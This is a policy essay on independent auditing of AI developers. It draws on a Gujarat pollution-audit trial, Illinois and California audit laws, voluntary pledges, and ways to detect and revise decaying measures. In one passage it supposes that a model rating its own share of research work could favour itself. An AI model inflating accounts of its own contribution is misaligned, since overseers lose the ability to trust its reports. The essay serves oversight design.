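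About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit, so honest reports mattered most to the worst polluters. The size of the effect is less certain, because a few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

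Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure what each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also support one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the work. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. The trial lasted only two years, so it doesn't show whether auditors would eventually have colluded with the people who checked them.

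### AI audits in late 2026

Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law otherwise largely follows California's and New York's rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have revenue above $500 million and a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The first audits are due to begin in 2028.

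| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who rechecks the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory, at a negotiated price | Visits on dates set in advance | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, trial | Random draw | Central fund, at a fixed fee | Visits on dates set in advance | Independent colleges, one reading in five |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The law assigns this to nobody |

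The Illinois law has some sensible protections. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor also sees unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

The ban on tying the fee to the result doesn't stop a developer from choosing a different auditor next year. If each annual audit earns the auditor $1 million in profit and an honest, critical report would lose it four more years of work, that report would cost it $4 million. The law sets no penalty for an auditor that files a false report. It entitles state officials to see only a version redacted by the developer, which makes the audit harder to check.

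The developer also influences what the auditor looks for, because the audit covers compliance with the developer's own safety framework, including its capability thresholds. A developer that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" will pass more easily than one that promises to stop a release when a model reaches a stated score.

Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat arrangement. The state's law already requires large developers to share its administrative costs, so the state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few firms can audit a leading AI developer and some of them may have conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. A single, nonrenewable three-year term would give an AI auditor that time.

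With perhaps six developers to audit, the state should recheck part of every audit instead of repeating one audit in five. If an auditor has falsified 10 of its 50 findings, rechecking 10 at random gives about a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the falsified findings. Repeating one whole audit in five would give only a 20 percent chance of checking that auditor at all.

California has started with the auditors' qualifications. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Under it, the state will set up a system for qualifying and designating *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI systems, as ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* explains. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection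 Committee, covered both audits of compliance with state law and assessments against more advanced safety standards. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct.

Designation can keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's auditors were lenient even though they were certified. If developers can choose freely from an approved list, the auditors on it can still compete by being lenient. Complaints are unlikely to expose this, because a developer has no reason to complain about a lenient audit. A discussion draft in Congress, described by DLA Piper (2026), would go further by having the federal government license and oversee the auditors, though developers would still hire them.

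Other arrangements are voluntary. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for an external auditor alongside internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company that disliked its auditor's findings could replace the auditor without breaking the law.

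In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see problems during training and internal use that a yearly auditor would learn about only from documents. But under a voluntary pledge, a company can decide whom to admit and when to end the arrangement. Evaluators who want to stay have a reason not to upset their hosts, no matter who pays them. A fixed term would help, as would a right to report to a regulator without the company's permission. A second group of evaluators could recheck a sample of the first group's findings.

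### When a developer measures itself

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

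Disclosing this was useful, but it doesn't make the ratings independent. Anthropic decides what counts as leading, and its models could have blind spots that favour their own work. If it used a newer model for the later ratings, the change of rater could account for part of the increase. None of this shows that the figure is too high, since a model could just as easily underrate its contribution.

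Outsiders could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings. If they judged that Claude led 18 percent of the sampled tasks and the model judged that it led 26 percent, a regulator would know roughly how far apart the two methods were. Rating old and new tasks with the same version of the model would show whether a change of rater had affected the trend. These checks would matter much more if a law imposed duties once Claude led, say, 50 percent of tasks, because Anthropic would then have a reason to define leadership more narrowly.

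### Signs that a measure is decaying

A measure can keep producing plausible numbers long after it has stopped tracking its goal. An article in Issues in Science and Technology recommends a standing review to check whether measures still correspond to the risks or abilities they were meant to track. The warning signs it lists include sudden top scores, shrinking differences between leading systems, and test gains without matching results in real use. Bunched results and incidents among models that passed are also worth watching. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation.

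| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on the main measure but not on an audit measure | The two measures cover different things | Compare results only where they overlap |
| Bunching beside a threshold | Developers made real changes and stopped when they had done enough | Have someone else repeat the measurement |
| Scores suddenly reach the maximum | Developers found a method that really works | Write new questions of equal difficulty |
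| Differences between developers shrink | Weaker developers adopted the best safeguards | Use harder questions and a different type of test |
| Incidents among models that passed | More people used the models, or reporting improved | Compare incidents with use and with independent reports |

To judge whether a test still works, a regulator needs records of how much people use the models as well as how many incidents occur. Suppose past results suggest that models that pass the test will cause an average of two incidents a year. Six or more in one year would then happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But if people used the models three times as much that year, the regulator should expect six. The records of use and incidents may be poor. The Issues in Science and Technology article cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that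 monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it.

A single sign should start an investigation, not automatically retire the measure. If each of the five signs has a 10 percent chance of appearing in a year for innocent reasons, and they appear independently, the regulator will see at least one in about 41 percent of years. Several signs together are stronger evidence, unless they have the same innocent cause. For example, a real advance in safety could both raise scores to the maximum and shrink the differences between developers.

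The audit measure may itself be wrong. When NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990, its images were blurred because the main mirror was the wrong shape by just over two microns. The instruments used to test the mirror were badly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check. Because the error was consistent, engineers could work out what had happened and correct for it. A regulator should also find out how a measure has failed before replacing it. If a test overstates every model's safety by about the same amount, a correction may be enough. If it overstates safety only for models trained on its questions, the regulator needs new questions or a different kind of test.

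### Keeping a number tied to its purpose

A legislature can state what a measure is for in a *purpose clause*. For a compute threshold, it might write that the threshold is meant to identify models capable of severe harm, and that courts and officials must interpret it accordingly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends such clauses partly because they remind officials that the threshold is only a proxy, but acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

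A purpose clause helps most when a law's wording is ambiguous, and may not be enough when the wording is plain. In 1992 the US Congress required royalties on digital recording equipment, expecting digital tape to become the usual way to copy music at home. The law's definition of a digital music recording plainly excluded files on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law didn't cover the player, even though this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

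An *anti-avoidance clause* goes further by letting a regulator disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape a duty, as many tax laws do. For example, a developer might train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then transfer it to a partner that trains it with another 2 × 10²⁵. If the transfer had no other serious purpose, the regulator could count both amounts toward a 10²⁶ threshold. Because purpose may be difficult to prove, the law could require the developer to show a commercial reason for the transfer. If a company had a real commercial reason for a change that also made the measure misleading, the clause wouldn't apply, and the regulator would have to revise the measure.

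Broad rules can also cover ordinary conduct. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, prohibits using a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this could make it a crime to share a password with a partner or check social media at work. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules before courts narrowed the law. An anti-avoidance clause in an AI law should therefore include examples, and developers should be able to ask for a ruling before they start an expensive training run.

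### Who may revise a measure, and how quickly

Legislatures are usually too slow to update technical numbers, so they can let an agency do it. American agencies normally have to publish a proposal, consider comments and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. They can sometimes issue a rule immediately and take comments afterwards, as the Commerce Department did when it extended its chip controls in 2023, but companies may challenge such rules in court. A law can reduce this risk by stating what the agency may change and within what limits. For example, it might let the agency set a compute threshold anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, but require a new vote by the legislature to replace compute with another measure.

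The usefulness of a required review depends on the questions it has to answer. From 2029 the Illinois agency must report each year on AI incidents and recommend updates to the law, "if any". It could satisfy the duty to recommend updates with a sentence saying that none is needed. The Institute for Law and AI's article warns that agencies often treat periodic reviews as box-ticking, though it says reviews often work well outside the United States. A stronger clause would require the agency to compare the measure with independent evidence and name any dangerous models it had missed.

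Reviewers should also ask whether the regulator is measuring the right thing. Issues in Science and Technology uses the management theorist Chris Argyris' term *double-loop learning* for questioning the assumptions behind a measure as well as adjusting it. Under this approach, officials running the supercomputer export controls would have had to ask why they were still measuring single machines, rather than only raising the speed threshold.

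The magazine's article also recommends *sunset clauses*, under which a measure expires unless someone shows that it still works. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the measure, but it also lets a developer escape the duty to test by delaying the decision. The clause should therefore end a particular test without ending the duty to test. If officials miss the deadline, a cruder measure could apply until they agree on a replacement.

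Fast revision makes it harder for developers to plan. A company that has reserved chips for a six-month training run needs to know which rules will apply when the run ends. The regulator could apply a new threshold only to runs that begin at least three months after the announcement, with an exception for urgent dangers. But some companies would start runs early to keep the old rules, so the exemption for earlier runs should end after a fixed time and shouldn't cover major training done later.

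Developers can also game the revision by lobbying for a measure that is easier to satisfy, just as they can while a rule is still a draft. A weaker rule would save a few companies a lot of money, while the benefits of keeping the stronger one are spread across the public, so fewer people have a strong reason to defend it.

Frequent reviews give lobbyists more chances to win concessions. If each review has an independent 10 percent chance of ending in an unjustified concession, ten yearly reviews have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one. Two reviews in the same decade have a 19 percent chance, but they would leave a bad measure in place for longer. A regulator could collect evidence every year and revise the measure only when the evidence meets conditions published in advance. Developers would then find it harder to win a concession by presenting their own costs as proof that the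 measure had failed. They should still be able to submit evidence, because they will sometimes be right.

Evaluators with different interests can also make lobbying harder. A company that sells tests may exaggerate their faults to sell replacements, while a developer's auditor may prefer a test its client passes. If a university group that has no contracts with either finds the same fault, the regulator has better grounds for changing the test.

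### Replacing a test without losing the record

When a regulator replaces one test with another, it may no longer be able to tell whether models have become safer. If the average score drops from 80 to 65, newer models could be less safe, or the new test could be harder. The regulator can distinguish between these explanations by running both tests on the same models for a time.

In one possible result, model A scores 70 on the old test and 55 on the new one, model B scores 76 and 62, and model C scores 90 and 52. The new test seems to be about 15 points harder for A and B, but C's score drops 38 points, perhaps because its developer prepared it for the old test. The regulator should investigate C before using it to calculate a conversion. If A and B are typical, a later model that scores 65 on the new test would probably have scored about 80 on the old one. This estimate would be more reliable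 if it were based on many more models, including some built before developers had a reason to prepare for either test.

During the overlap, the old test can remain binding while nothing depends on the new one, so the new test is a useful audit measure. It will become less useful as developers who know it will soon count start preparing for it. A short overlap with private questions limits that problem. After the change, the regulator can occasionally bring back the old test, as researchers did in the American school district where scores had fallen on a test that teachers no longer prepared for.

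All this requires access to older models. The Illinois law makes developers keep the full audit report for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards, but it doesn't require them to keep the model. A regulator that introduces a better test in 2030 can't use it to find out how safe a 2028 model was unless someone has kept a copy.
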